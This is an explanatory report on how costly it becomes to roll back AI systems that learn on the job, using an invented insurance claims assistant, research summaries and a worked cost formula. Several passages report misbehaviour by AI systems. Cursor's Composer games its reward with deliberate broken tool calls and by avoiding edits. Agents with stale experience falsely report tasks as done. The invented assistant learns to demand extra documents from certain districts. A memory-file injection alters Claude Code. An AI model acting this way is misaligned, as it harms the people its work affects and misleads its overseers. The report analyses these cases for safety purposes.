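# The rising cost of reverting an AI system that has learned on the job

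## What does it mean to revert an AI system that has learned on the job?

Reversion, or rollback, means replacing the current version of a system with an earlier one. Software companies do this routinely when an update goes wrong, and AI companies can do it too, because they keep copies of earlier models. The choice becomes harder when a system keeps learning after release. The earlier version may not have the fault, but it also lacks everything the system has since learned on the job, which people may now rely on. They may prefer a patch, which corrects the fault in the current version and keeps the rest of what it has learned.

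### Frozen models and saved copies

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network influences the others. Training gradually adjusts these numbers. A checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one moment, and anyone who has the file can load it to restore the model exactly as it was then.

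Developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) highlights the freezing step, which is easy to overlook. A frozen model's weights do not change while people use it. To improve the model, the developer collects feedback, trains a new version separately, tests it and releases it. A government institute that tests a model before release is therefore testing the same model that users will get.

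Learning during use breaks this sequence. The Initiative's example is an imaginary coding assistant whose weights shift a little every time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from those the evaluators tested. Nothing marks the point at which a model that changes with every interaction becomes a new version, so somebody has to decide when to save a copy. If nobody does, there is nothing to go back to. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan's abstract for a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, says more broadly that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static model.

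Few commercial products yet learn this way in their weights. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) noted that Cursor updates the model behind its code-completion tool several times a day, but that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. A system with frozen weights can still change through use, however. *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools) improve over a series of office assignments. It keeps every agent's weights frozen and lets only the material around the model carry over from task to task. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that memory settings and standing instructions can also change what a fixed model does from one session to the next. Reloading the weights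 of such a system will not remove a fault, because the weights never changed. On-the-job learning is therefore best defined as any lasting change that comes from use, wherever the system keeps it, and the system's learned state is the sum of these changes.

### A claims assistant with a fault

Suppose an insurer starts using an AI assistant to handle household claims on 1 January. The assistant reads each claim, asks for documents, proposes a settlement and passes unusual cases to staff. Over the year it learns which repair firms overcharge, how the insurer's adjusters want a file laid out and how the policy wording applies to unusual cases. Managers judge it by how quickly it closes files. The insurer saves a full copy of the system at the end of every month.

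In December an auditor finds that the assistant asks claimants from certain districts for more documents than it asks of others. Nobody instructed it to do this. Many of those claimants gave up and their files closed, so the assistant learned that asking for more documents gets files closed. Tests on the saved copies show the habit from May onward but not in April, so the April copy is the last good one.

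The example is invented, but both parts have precedents in the literature. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software firm that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The mechanism resembles a result in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), where researchers gave language models a store of past cases with the feedback each had earned, across 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. A customer-service agent began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for, because refunds had coincided with high ratings. Without the stored cases, none of the models behaved unsafely. In a simulated run of 100 exchanges, the researchers found that such a change can come abruptly, after particular incidents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*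 (2026) calls this process "memory misevolution", in which an agent saves its well-rated interactions and later imitates them in cases that look similar. These staged tests establish that an agent can learn a fault from useful experience, but they don't measure how often this happens in deployment.

### Where the learning sits, and what reverting removes

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning in a model's weights from learning in its harness, the software and files around the model. How much a reversion removes depends heavily on where the learning is stored.

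A lesson stored in a model's weights is spread over numbers that also hold everything else the model can do. The insurer could not delete only the habit; it could load the April checkpoint, but it would also lose eight months of knowledge about repair firms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that one can delete a harmful document that a system has retrieved, but removing a harmful pattern from weights is closer to brain surgery, and nobody knows how to do it reliably. Reverting can also restore what later learning overwrote. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a model's safety training can be overwritten too because it sits in the same weights as its other skills.

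Developers can instead freeze the model and add a small set of new weights on top, most commonly with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction for general readers, compares this to putting a sticky note over a recipe in a cookbook. Removing the new weights leaves the original model intact. Some methods in Hou and colleagues' survey keep separate add-ons for separate tasks, so an insurer could in principle drop the one for document requests and keep the one for repair costs. But within a single add-on, good and bad lessons are as hard to separate as they are in the full weights. A commenter on Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on learning in the weights, proposed removable LoRAs to add skills without damaging the model, but was unsure how well this would work.

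A memory made of texts is easier to revert. The assistant writes notes on past claims, searches them when a new claim comes in and reads the relevant ones before it answers. Staff can delete one note and keep the others, or restore the whole collection to its April state if someone saved it. However, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that deleting a record usually changes one index, while summaries and other copies derived from it survive. A note about the troublesome districts may be gone while a monthly digest still repeats its advice. What staff can undo also depends on how the memory is stored. They can edit single entries in an ordinary search index but cannot return the index to a given date, which a complete log of events allows.

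Skills and instructions make up the rest. A skill is a stored procedure, often program code, that the agent can reuse. Instructions are standing rules that it reads before starting work. Both are often plain files, so engineers can restore an earlier version much as they would with code. Small edits to these files can have large effects. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers altered the behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, across sessions and projects by planting malicious instructions in its memory file. Restoring a clean version of the file undoes this sort of change, but it also removes every useful rule added since that version was saved.

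Lessons can also move from external storage into a model's weights. Hou and colleagues describe a method called SKILL0, which collects skills in an external library and then trains selected ones into the weights. After that, deleting the library entry no longer deletes the skill. One reason to train skills into the weights is that, in the survey's comparison, the model recalls material outside the weights less dependably and has less room for it, although such material is easier to write and read. The most useful lessons may therefore end up in the weights, where an operator can remove them only together with everything else.

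A working reversion usually has to cover several of these places at once. The recovery package in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) may include the old configuration, matching versions of the agent's tools, the settings that route requests between versions, and a snapshot of the memory. This package restores only the system. Ding and colleagues distinguish rolling back an agent's internal state from rolling back a half-finished task and from reversing effects in the outside world. For the insurer, these are the assistant's notes, its open claims and the letters it has already sent. Loading the April copy does not bring back the claimants who gave up in June. The restored agent also does not know what it did after April, so it may issue the same payment twice unless a separate record prevents it. Only 27 of the 435 works offer any form of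 rollback, and Ding and colleagues found none that reports how well recovery worked after corruption or what it cost.

### Bounded and legible updates

Two distinctions from *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani et al., 2026), a sequence of six posts on LessWrong, help to tell easy cases from hard ones. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls updates unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested before release, and bounded if there is a limit to the drift. The second distinction is whether people can read what the agent has learned. Notes in ordinary language are legible, while changes to the weights are mostly opaque, although interpretable changes are possible. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

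A bound on learning limits how far the current system can have moved from the tested version it started from, and so roughly how different the restored version will seem to its users. It doesn't limit the value of what is lost, since even a short file of bounded notes may be worth a great deal. Legibility affects how much of the learning has to be removed. If the assistant's lesson about districts is a sentence in a file, a member of staff can find and delete it. But if the lesson is an opaque change to the weights, the insurer can see only the behaviour, and the sure way to remove the cause is to remove eight months of learning with it.

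The sequence also distinguishes between individual and shared memories. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* raises the concern that undesirable goals might spread between copies of a model through a shared memory. A shared memory would also complicate reversion. If several insurers' assistants learned from the same store, removing a lesson from it to revert one assistant would also remove that lesson for the others.

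*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, by Subramani and co-authors, favors future agents that keep their memories in natural language that people can edit, and it lists the ability to roll back an update as one mark of a controllable system. The paper considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the general public, but adds that competition from openly available models could change this. Steven Byrnes, whom the paper quotes at length, disputes that text is always enough. He holds that the most open-ended learning, such as inventing whole new fields of knowledge, would require continual changes to the weights. Claims handling is hardly that open-ended, and the paper finds it plausible that bounded, legible learning will suffice for most office work.

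### Reverting, patching, suspending, replacing

Instead of reverting to the April system, the insurer can patch the December one by deleting the offending notes, adding a rule about equal treatment or training the model further on corrected cases. It can also suspend the assistant and let staff handle the claims, which leaves the learned state stored but unused. Or it can replace the assistant with another model. Notes and instructions may carry over to the new model, but learning in the old model's weights generally will not.

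The distinction between patching and reverting is not always clear in practice. Engineers may say they are rolling back an update when they delete a single note. In this report, that counts as a patch because the rest of the learned state stays in place. Reverting means restoring an earlier version as a whole.

Reversion is a useful way to control an AI system because nobody has to understand the fault. The insurer needs a saved copy of the assistant and good reason to think that the copy is sound. If it patches the assistant instead, it has to work out what went wrong and where the lesson is stored, and it may get either wrong. With a frozen model, reversion restores exactly the same system because the weights and configuration are the same, so the old test results apply again.

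An AI system can be restored exactly to an earlier state, which is an advantage over the human institutions whose work it may take over. A ministry that has developed bad habits over a year can repeal a rule or dismiss an official, but it cannot return its staff, their working relationships and their memories to how they were a year earlier. Safety engineers already count on being able to restore AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to arguing that a system is acceptably safe, includes rollback controls in its template for systems that keep changing. These controls protect people only if their owners are willing to use them.

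### The argument

The reason to doubt that willingness can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. A system that learns on the job acquires things of value to the people and firms that use it.
2. Reverting the system removes what it has learned since the earlier version.
3. The resulting loss grows with the time the system has spent learning since that version.
4. Those who decide whether to revert feel this loss more than they feel the harm of a fault left in place.

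Conclusion: they will tend to patch the faulty version instead of reverting it, and the tendency will strengthen with time.

The whole argument is a reconstruction from works that each supply a part of it, some for a different purpose. Knoche comes close to the first premise by imagining companies that pay for continually updated checkpoints trained on their own code, documents and internal messages, until the assistant has more institutional context than any single employee. This is a forecast of what firms would buy, and how much deployed systems gain from experience is a separate empirical question. The second premise follows from the definition of reversion, provided that nobody has saved the useful lessons elsewhere. The third post of the LessWrong sequence approaches this premise through a safety concern, that people will be unable to simply remove opaque memories when an agent has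 drifted too far.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* is the closest source for the third premise. It predicts that once developers have built tools around text-based memories and use those memories to find errors, switching to another way of learning will become harder. The paper is about choosing between learning methods, and it suggests using this effect to keep learning legible. Applying the same reasoning to versions of a single system goes a step further. It suggests that the loss from reverting can grow both because the system knows more and because people have arranged more of their work around what it knows. The premise would fail if learning soon levelled off, or if old lessons went stale as fast as new ones arrived.

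Wilf-Townsend gives background for the fourth premise but does not state the premise itself. He argues that learning in use moves control over a model from the laboratory that built it to users who understand it less, and he leaves open who should be liable when it goes wrong. In the example, the insurer would notice slower work on the day it went back to the April copy, while the fault harms claimants, many of whom do not know they were treated differently. A regulator with the power to fine the insurer, or a court that awarded damages, could give the insurer more reason to revert than to keep the faulty version.

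The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a patch is available and looks good enough. If the patch really is good enough, patching is sensible and the insurer loses nothing by it. The argument raises a safety concern when the patch only hides the fault, or when the insurer would choose the patch even after being told that it might only hide the fault.

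## How much do deployed systems learn on the job, and what is it worth?

If an AI system improves little on the job, restoring an old copy loses little, and nobody has much reason to resist it. Most people who expect large improvements base this on a comparison with human employees, who are usually worth far more after a year than in their first week.

### The comparison with human workers

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and that raw intelligence matters less. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models to rewrite automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and draft essays with him for the show, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good at their jobs by noticing small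 things and thinking about what he and the audience liked.

Users can write a model better instructions, but Patel thought this a poor substitute for practice. He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying. Models do improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph himself, the model's next suggestions were often good. But the model lost what it had learned when the session ended, and summaries preserved it badly. Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together earlier, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

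In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel described the laboratories' main bet as training models on millions of tasks with checkable answers, in the hope that the skills carry over to everything else. Such training works best when thousands of copies can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Nobody can rerun a court case or the founding of a company that way, so a model would have to learn such work from scarce and ambiguous experience. Patel estimated that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users and learn almost nothing from it, although only real use reveals what organisations need and what mistakes the model makes there.

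Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay that learning on the job is very useful, but he doubted that its absence was the main obstacle. He thought the AI systems of the time failed at most useful tasks because they were easily confused or bad at working independently. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, would probably solve Patel's transcript problem if someone turned it into an easy-to-use product. His first point will apply less as models get better at working independently, because missing context will then be more likely to hold them back.

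### Notes in place of weight updates

Patel's second essay argues that lasting learning requires changing the model's weights. A model cannot keep adding to its working text forever, and he argues that compressing experience in memory helps people generalise from it. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay by a developer who uses the methods it describes in his own software projects, disputes that the weights need to change. With these methods, the weights stay the same, but when the model finishes a task it writes short memories that every later session will read and longer documentation that later sessions can search when necessary.

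The essay uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this arrangement can hold. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word) and needs half of that space for its current task. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories and the model does ten tasks a day, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which takes over the notes, compresses them and continues adding to them. Training a firm's experience into the weights looks less attractive, because even a month of one firm's work is very little training data and the firm might have to repeat the training for each new model.

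The weak point of this approach is writing the notes. A model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, then explain it briefly in terms the fresh copy will understand. *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that current models do this only moderately well, and proposes training them to do it better by scoring how later copies perform with the notes. Its author had not tested the proposal.

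A simple version of the scheme already works in practice. *JARVIS* (2026) describes a laboratory bench on which Claude Opus 5.5 designs, builds and tests circuit boards. The model retains no memory between sessions, so everything it has learned about the bench is in the files it keeps for each machine. Each file lists the machine's settings and limits, procedures that have worked, and every failure with its cause and fix. The model reads the file before using the machine.

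Both sides of this dispute expect accumulated context to be valuable, but they disagree about where it will be stored. If *Prosaic Continual Learning* is right, a firm could revert to an older model and keep its notes, unless the fault was in the notes.

### Models retrained from their users

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, uses what it learns from users to update the weights of Composer, its programming model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score, or reward.

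In each cycle, Cursor's software records how programmers respond to the current version of Composer, and the company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, producing a new checkpoint. Engineers then test the checkpoint, including on the company's own CursorBench, to see whether anything has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The speed also helps the training, because the feedback is about the same model that Cursor is adjusting, or nearly the same one. With older data, training would be more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps.

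Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and it does not report how many users took part, how uncertain the figures are or how many cycles the gains took. Cursor first used the method on Tab, its code-completion tool, and calls it highly effective there but gives no numbers.

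A few percent may be worth a lot to a company with many users, but it is far less than what Patel's editors gained. The learning is also of a different kind, because Cursor pools feedback from all its users to train a shared model, so Composer's gains don't consist of knowledge about any one client. If Cursor went back a version, a firm that relies on Composer would lose a little general quality but keep its own code, documents and instructions. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would bring its method closer to that of the insurer's assistant.

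Composer also learned faults from its users' responses. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which it had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to avoid a low score by making a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Engineers stopped this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and code it had not written could not lower its score. This fault was harder to see because it looked like politeness. Composer's rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

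The fault in the insurer's assistant arises in the same way. Cursor dealt with both of its faults by changing the training setup, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention restoring an earlier checkpoint. They argue that such faults are less likely to last when real people use the model, because users with work to do will not put up with them and each occurrence becomes a kind of bug report. This works for Composer because the programmers who give the feedback also suffer from the fault. At the insurer, managers give the feedback but claimants bear the harm.

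*CARE* (2026) comes closer to a single firm's experience. It describes a customer-service model with 31 billion parameters at a multilingual food-delivery business. Reviewers examine the model's failures and decide whether the model or another part of the service was at fault. The model is trained only on its own failures, and engineers fix the rest. Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases found on inspection fell below that of the system already in use, and user satisfaction rose to the same level. The company had first trained the model on records of the older system's work, so part of the gain was catching up with that system.

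The main benefit of learning from use can also be a faster system that is cheaper to run. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2026) reports on a company assistant whose developers used feedback from staff to fine-tune its components. In the component that routes each question, they replaced a model of 70 billion weights with one of 8 billion. The small model was right 96% of the time and cut the delay by 70%. A second component, which rephrases questions, became 3.7% more accurate and 40% faster. If the developers went back to the large model, the assistant would still work but would be slower and more expensive to run.

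### What agents gain from a memory

The most direct way to measure the value of accumulated experience is to run two copies of an agent on the same work and let only one keep what it learns. The copy without a memory stands in for an agent whose owner has reverted it to its state at deployment. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this with five leading agents on machine-learning problems from nine task families, such as time-series forecasting. Both copies had the same tasks, data and time. All five agents found stronger solutions sooner when they kept what they had learned from earlier tasks.

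Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Engram*, measured a similar gain at Meta. Their agent tunes Meta's advertising models, and each trial of a new setting costs money. Without a memory, the agent uses some of its trials to relearn what earlier ones had shown. The researchers stored the results of past trials with the reasoning behind them, and had the agent check whether that evidence applied to the model at hand. On two advertising models, the agent with this memory needed 47% fewer trials to match what the agent without it reached in 32, and it ended with a better model on average. An owner who wiped the memory would have to pay for many of those trials again.

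*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes how IBM added a memory of past lessons to CUGA, an assistant made up of several cooperating agents. The first evaluation, on 50 tasks, found no significant effect on how many tasks the assistant completed or how many steps it took. The researchers later discovered that a software bug had kept new lessons from being saved, so the memory had never grown beyond its initial contents. A firm can therefore believe that its assistant is learning when it is not. After the researchers fixed the bug, the memory helped with two different underlying models. In one of the paper's comparisons, an agent without a memory completed 87.5 to 88.1% of its tasks, while one that kept all its lessons in consolidated form completed 92.9 to 93.5%. A gain of about five points is useful, though the agent was already completing most tasks without a memory.

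A saved lesson also doesn't help if the agent never reads it. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) tested this with an agent that diagnoses faults in industrial equipment. The operating journal held lessons from earlier faults, and for two tasks the lesson was also in the text that the agent reads at the start. Removing it from that text lowered the diagnosis score from 0.885 to 0.642 on one task and from 1.019 to 0.856 on the other. The journal entry behind each lesson was still available, but the agent called the search tool in only 4 of 24 trials. In a larger set of 80 diagnosis trials, two of the four models never searched the journal.

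Some of the most valuable experience is in documents that people write. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes equipment maintenance at Bosch, where senior engineers add their insights to the standard procedures so that junior colleagues can find the cause of a breakdown. An earlier assistant at the company retrieved documents for each question with an average accuracy of only 61.5%. The agents in *Mind the Gap* (2026) help write the documents. When customers' questions expose missing or confusing documentation, the system identifies the gap, a person or an agent drafts the missing text, and later answers draw on it. The model needs no retraining, and a firm that keeps its knowledge in ordinary documents has less to lose when it reverts its AI system.

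### Comparing the methods

Most of these studies compare one method with no learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, rewrite the instructions or a playbook without changing the weights. Others change the weights by training on examples or by reinforcement learning. Two more compress information into a small add-on or temporary changes.

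The researchers train the model on a series of tasks and test it on all of them after each stage. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j after stage i, where stage 0 is the untrained model and K is the last stage. For each task k before the last, R(K, k) − R(k, k) is the change in accuracy from when the model learned the task to the end of the series. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, and a negative value means that the model has forgotten. Forward transfer is the average of R(k−1, k) − R(0, k), the head start that earlier stages gave the model on a task it had not yet reached.

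Reverting from stage K to stage i changes the accuracy on task j by R(i, j) − R(K, j), which can be calculated from the same table of scores. If the model has forgotten an old task since stage i, this number is positive and the reversion restores the skill.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A user who cared mostly about finance would have been better off reverting to the version from the end of the finance stage. Self-distillation, in which the previous version of the model acts as a teacher for the next, was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's level on all three tasks.

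Self-distillation did much worse when facts changed. In a test using monthly copies of Wikipedia, the model had to learn what had changed while keeping what had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts, scoring 0.24 on them, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The reinforcement-learning method GRPO did better at learning changes without damaging the rest. However, it struggled in another experiment, where the model had to predict share prices from company filings and the feedback was mostly noise.

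The last experiment most resembles office work. Agents carried out chains of steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The small model could not complete any three-step chains at first, but completed 40% of them after training that changed its weights. That training used records of a stronger agent's successes, so the gain is weak evidence of what a system learns from its own work. Every version failed nearly all of the ten-step chains.

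No method was best in every setting, and the researchers warn that the pattern may change with larger models or with models that reason at length before answering. A method that builds skills steadily but handles changed facts badly could be a poor choice for an insurer whose policy wordings change every year. The value of what the insurer's assistant had learned would depend on how often the facts it relied on changed.

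### When experience adds nothing or does harm

A rising score can overstate what an agent has learned. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) followed an agent that converts database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL and stores its experience. Over seven checkpoints, its memory grew from zero to 311 entries, while its score for agreement with reference solutions rose from 0.141 to 0.155, a statistically detectable but very small improvement. Until the sixth checkpoint, none of the stored experience had been verified as correct, so the agent was working only from examples of what to avoid. The second rise in the score followed a switch in the agent's strategy.

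Better storage alone may not help either. The survey by Ding and colleagues cites WorldMemArena, which tests separately how agents write, maintain, retrieve and use their memories. Better storage did not improve task performance in that test. Another study in the survey found that standard retrieval systems return out-of-date facts 15 to 40% of the time when the underlying knowledge keeps changing.

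*Experience Rot* (2026) found that out-of-date experience can leave an agent worse off than no experience. Agents learned to use a software service, which was then changed, for example by renaming a field or altering what a number meant. In one condition, agents with no experience or still-valid experience succeeded every time, while those with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 49% of runs. The agents with out-of-date experience had mostly stopped checking how the service worked. Across three conditions, at most 6% of them looked this up before first changing anything in the service, compared with 25 to 100% of agents with no experience. When the agents with out-of-date experience failed, they reported the task as done in at least 99% of cases, so a user would have had little warning.

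Checking less is also part of how experience saves time, so training agents out of it completely would be a mistake. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found a possible compromise. Agents that kept their experience as text needed fewer lookups. When the researchers also updated the weights with GRPO, the agents still needed fewer lookups but did more to inspect the task at hand and verify their work. A second training method, SDPO, did not reliably produce this combination.

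A memory can also decay while the agent maintains it. *Continual-ARC* (2026) cites an experiment with a series of visual puzzles in which a memory that the model kept rewriting helped the model at first and then made it perform worse. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites Zahn and Chana, who found that an agent lost 60% of the facts when it summarised its working text to save space. The agent also dropped some rules about how to behave, without any sign that it had done so. An insurer could lose a rule about equal treatment this way, and restoring an older copy of the notes would bring the rule back.

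These results complicate the first premise, because a system can accumulate a large memory without becoming more useful. They also mean that reverting a system can be a net gain. If a service has changed and the agent's habits have not, the agent's owner may get better work from a copy that never learned those habits. The owner may not realise this, however, because the experienced agent reports success whether or not its habits still work.

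### Present gains and forecasts

The largest benefits are still forecasts. Patel wrote in 2025 that if AI progress stopped entirely, the systems available then would displace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, largely because they could not build up context. He expected their value to jump suddenly once they could. Copies of a model could also combine what they learned in different jobs, which no human workforce can do. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

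Someone who had worked on the scenario AI 2027 replied with even odds for 2028, expecting AI systems to be speeding up AI research by then. In the scenario, full learning on the job arrives gradually, as developers add a round of training on workplace data every week and eventually every day. Cursor's five-hour cycle is already faster, although it covers only one product and pools its users' feedback. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any such breakthrough.

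The recorded gains are smaller and vary with the work. Composer's users keep slightly more of its edits, IBM's agent completes about five more tasks in a hundred, and Meta's agent saves nearly half its trials on a job where each trial is expensive. These figures support a modest version of the premise, that experience is worth having when similar tasks recur, the lessons remain true and the agent uses them. None of them measures the value in money, or what a client would lose if its own assistant forgot a year of work.

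The insurer would need to know this before deciding about the April copy, and the usual benchmarks don't measure it. *Continual-ARC* reviewed tests of continual learning and found none in which the range of tasks grows, supervision has a price and the system serves many users. A claims department has all three. The insurer could make its own estimate by giving a sample of this month's claims to both the December and April copies and having staff compare the results.

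## How does the cost of reverting grow over time?

The insurer could test the December and April copies on the same claims to learn how much worse the April copy works today. It would also need to know how long the difference will last, because the April copy starts learning again as soon as it returns to work. The reversion cost is the value lost from that day onward. It has several parts, which do not all grow at the same rate.

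### The parts of the cost

The most obvious loss is poorer work until the restored system catches up. The April copy closes files more slowly, accepts inflated estimates from repair firms that the December version had learned to treat as unreliable, and passes more cases to staff. This loss grows with the amount of useful learning after April and shrinks as the April copy relearns.

People also have to reteach the system. The assistant will relearn some lessons as new claims come in, but adjusters would have to repeat the corrections that taught it others. If the insurer pays its adjusters to spend two weeks going over old cases with the assistant, it will have fewer months of poor work. The insurer should therefore count the cost of the combination of reteaching and poor work it would choose, since adding the full cost of both would count the same loss twice.

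Meanwhile the staff have formed habits that fit the December version. *The User Adaptation Trap*, a blog essay by tianpan about chat models, argues that such habits can turn a rollback into a second disruption. Users of a model that has become too agreeable may start adding phrases such as "be critical" to their requests. When the developer restores a more balanced model, the same phrases make it needlessly harsh. The essay doesn't measure how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible. At the insurer, an adjuster who stopped checking repair estimates in the autumn may not start again when the April copy returns, even though that copy hasn't learned which firms overcharge. This part of the cost grows while people are adapting to the system and levels off once they settle into a routine.

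The work of sorting out interrupted tasks depends less on the system's age. On the day of the reversion, staff have to check every open claim to find out what the assistant has asked for, promised and paid. The amount of work depends on how many claims are open, so it is roughly the same in the first year as in the fifth, unless the insurer gives the assistant longer tasks as it improves.

The last part of the cost is renewed testing. The April tests covered how the copy worked with the policy wordings, prices and claims software then in use. If any of these have changed, the insurer has to check that the old copy works with the current versions. Much of this cost is fixed, but an older copy has missed more changes, so there is more to check.

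### Money already spent

Suppose the insurer spent €80,000 of staff time over the year on correcting the assistant. This is a sunk cost. The money is gone whether or not the insurer keeps the December version, so it should not affect the decision. The insurer should instead consider the cost of teaching the lessons again, which may be less than €80,000 because the adjusters now know which lessons matter. If the insurer plans to replace the assistant next month, that cost may be close to zero.

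The cost of learning a lesson is therefore a poor guide to the cost of losing it. An expensive lesson about a repair firm that has since closed is worth nothing, while one lucky claim may have taught the assistant something that saves money every week. The harm from the fault is also separate from the reversion cost, and the insurer weighs one against the other when choosing between reverting and patching.

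### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that what the assistant learns on the job can eventually be worth G = €100,000 a month to the insurer, compared with a copy that has just started work. The assistant learns quickly at first and more slowly later, so that after t months its learning adds

G(1 − e^(−t/τ))

euros a month. Here e is the constant 2.718..., and τ (tau) sets how slowly the assistant learns. With τ = 6, it reaches 63% of the eventual gain after six months, 86% after a year and 98% after two years. This is not an outlandish pace by human standards: the Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026 repeats a common remark that new employees take six months or more to become productive on balance.

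Now suppose that the insurer puts the assistant back to its first day when it is a months old. A further s months later, the version it gave up would have been adding G(1 − e^(−(a+s)/τ)) a month, because it too would have gone on learning. The restored version has learned for only s months and adds G(1 − e^(−s/τ)). The difference between them is

G(1 − e^(−a/τ)) × e^(−s/τ).

After a year of learning, the difference is about €86,000 a month at first. It falls to €32,000 after six months and €12,000 after twelve. Adding up the difference over all future months, which means integrating over s from zero to infinity, gives

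loss = Gτ(1 − e^(−a/τ)).

The formula covers only the poorer work and leaves out interest. The middle column of the table shows the loss at four ages. The right-hand column shows the loss if the insurer instead restores a sound copy from one month earlier.

| Age of the assistant | Loss from reverting to day zero | Loss from reverting by one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €92,000 | €92,000 |
| 6 months | €379,000 | €40,000 |
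| 12 months | €519,000 | €15,000 |
| 24 months | €589,000 | €2,000 |

The cost of reverting to day zero grows with the system's age, as the third premise of the argument requires, but it grows ever more slowly. The second year adds only €70,000, and the cost can never exceed Gτ, which is €600,000.

### What changes the result

The right-hand column uses a more general formula, in which the loss from reverting to a copy that had been learning for b months is Gτ(e^(−b/τ) − e^(−a/τ)). Going back from month 12 to a good copy from month 11 costs about €15,000, a small fraction of the €519,000 for starting again. The cost therefore depends mainly on how long the fault went unnoticed. The insurer's last good copy is from the end of April, so reverting at the end of December costs €227,000. It would have cost €87,000 if the auditor had found the habit by the end of June, and €297,000 if nobody had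 found it for another year.

With this learning curve, reverting a mature assistant loses less value than reverting a young one if people find the fault equally quickly in both, because a month of learning is worth much less in the second year than at the start. People become more reluctant to revert an assistant as it ages only if they have also overlooked the fault for a long time or have no good recent copy.

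The speed of relearning matters as much as the amount lost. If the insurer has stored its past claims and the corrections to them, the restored copy can relearn from these without waiting for new claims. If this replay closes the gap ten times as fast, the τ of the recovery is 0.6 months, and the cost of going back to day zero after a year falls by 90%, to €52,000. The insurer would also have to pay for the computing and leave out the cases that taught the assistant the fault.

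Both results depend on the assumption that learning levels off. Suppose instead that every month of experience adds another €10,000 to the assistant's monthly output indefinitely. After a year, the assistant produces €120,000 a month more than a fresh copy. A restored copy would improve by €10,000 each month, but so would the version it replaced, so the gap would stay at €120,000. The insurer would lose €2.88 million over the next two years, compared with €509,000 under the first curve. Even going back by a single month would cost €240,000 over two years, however old the assistant was.

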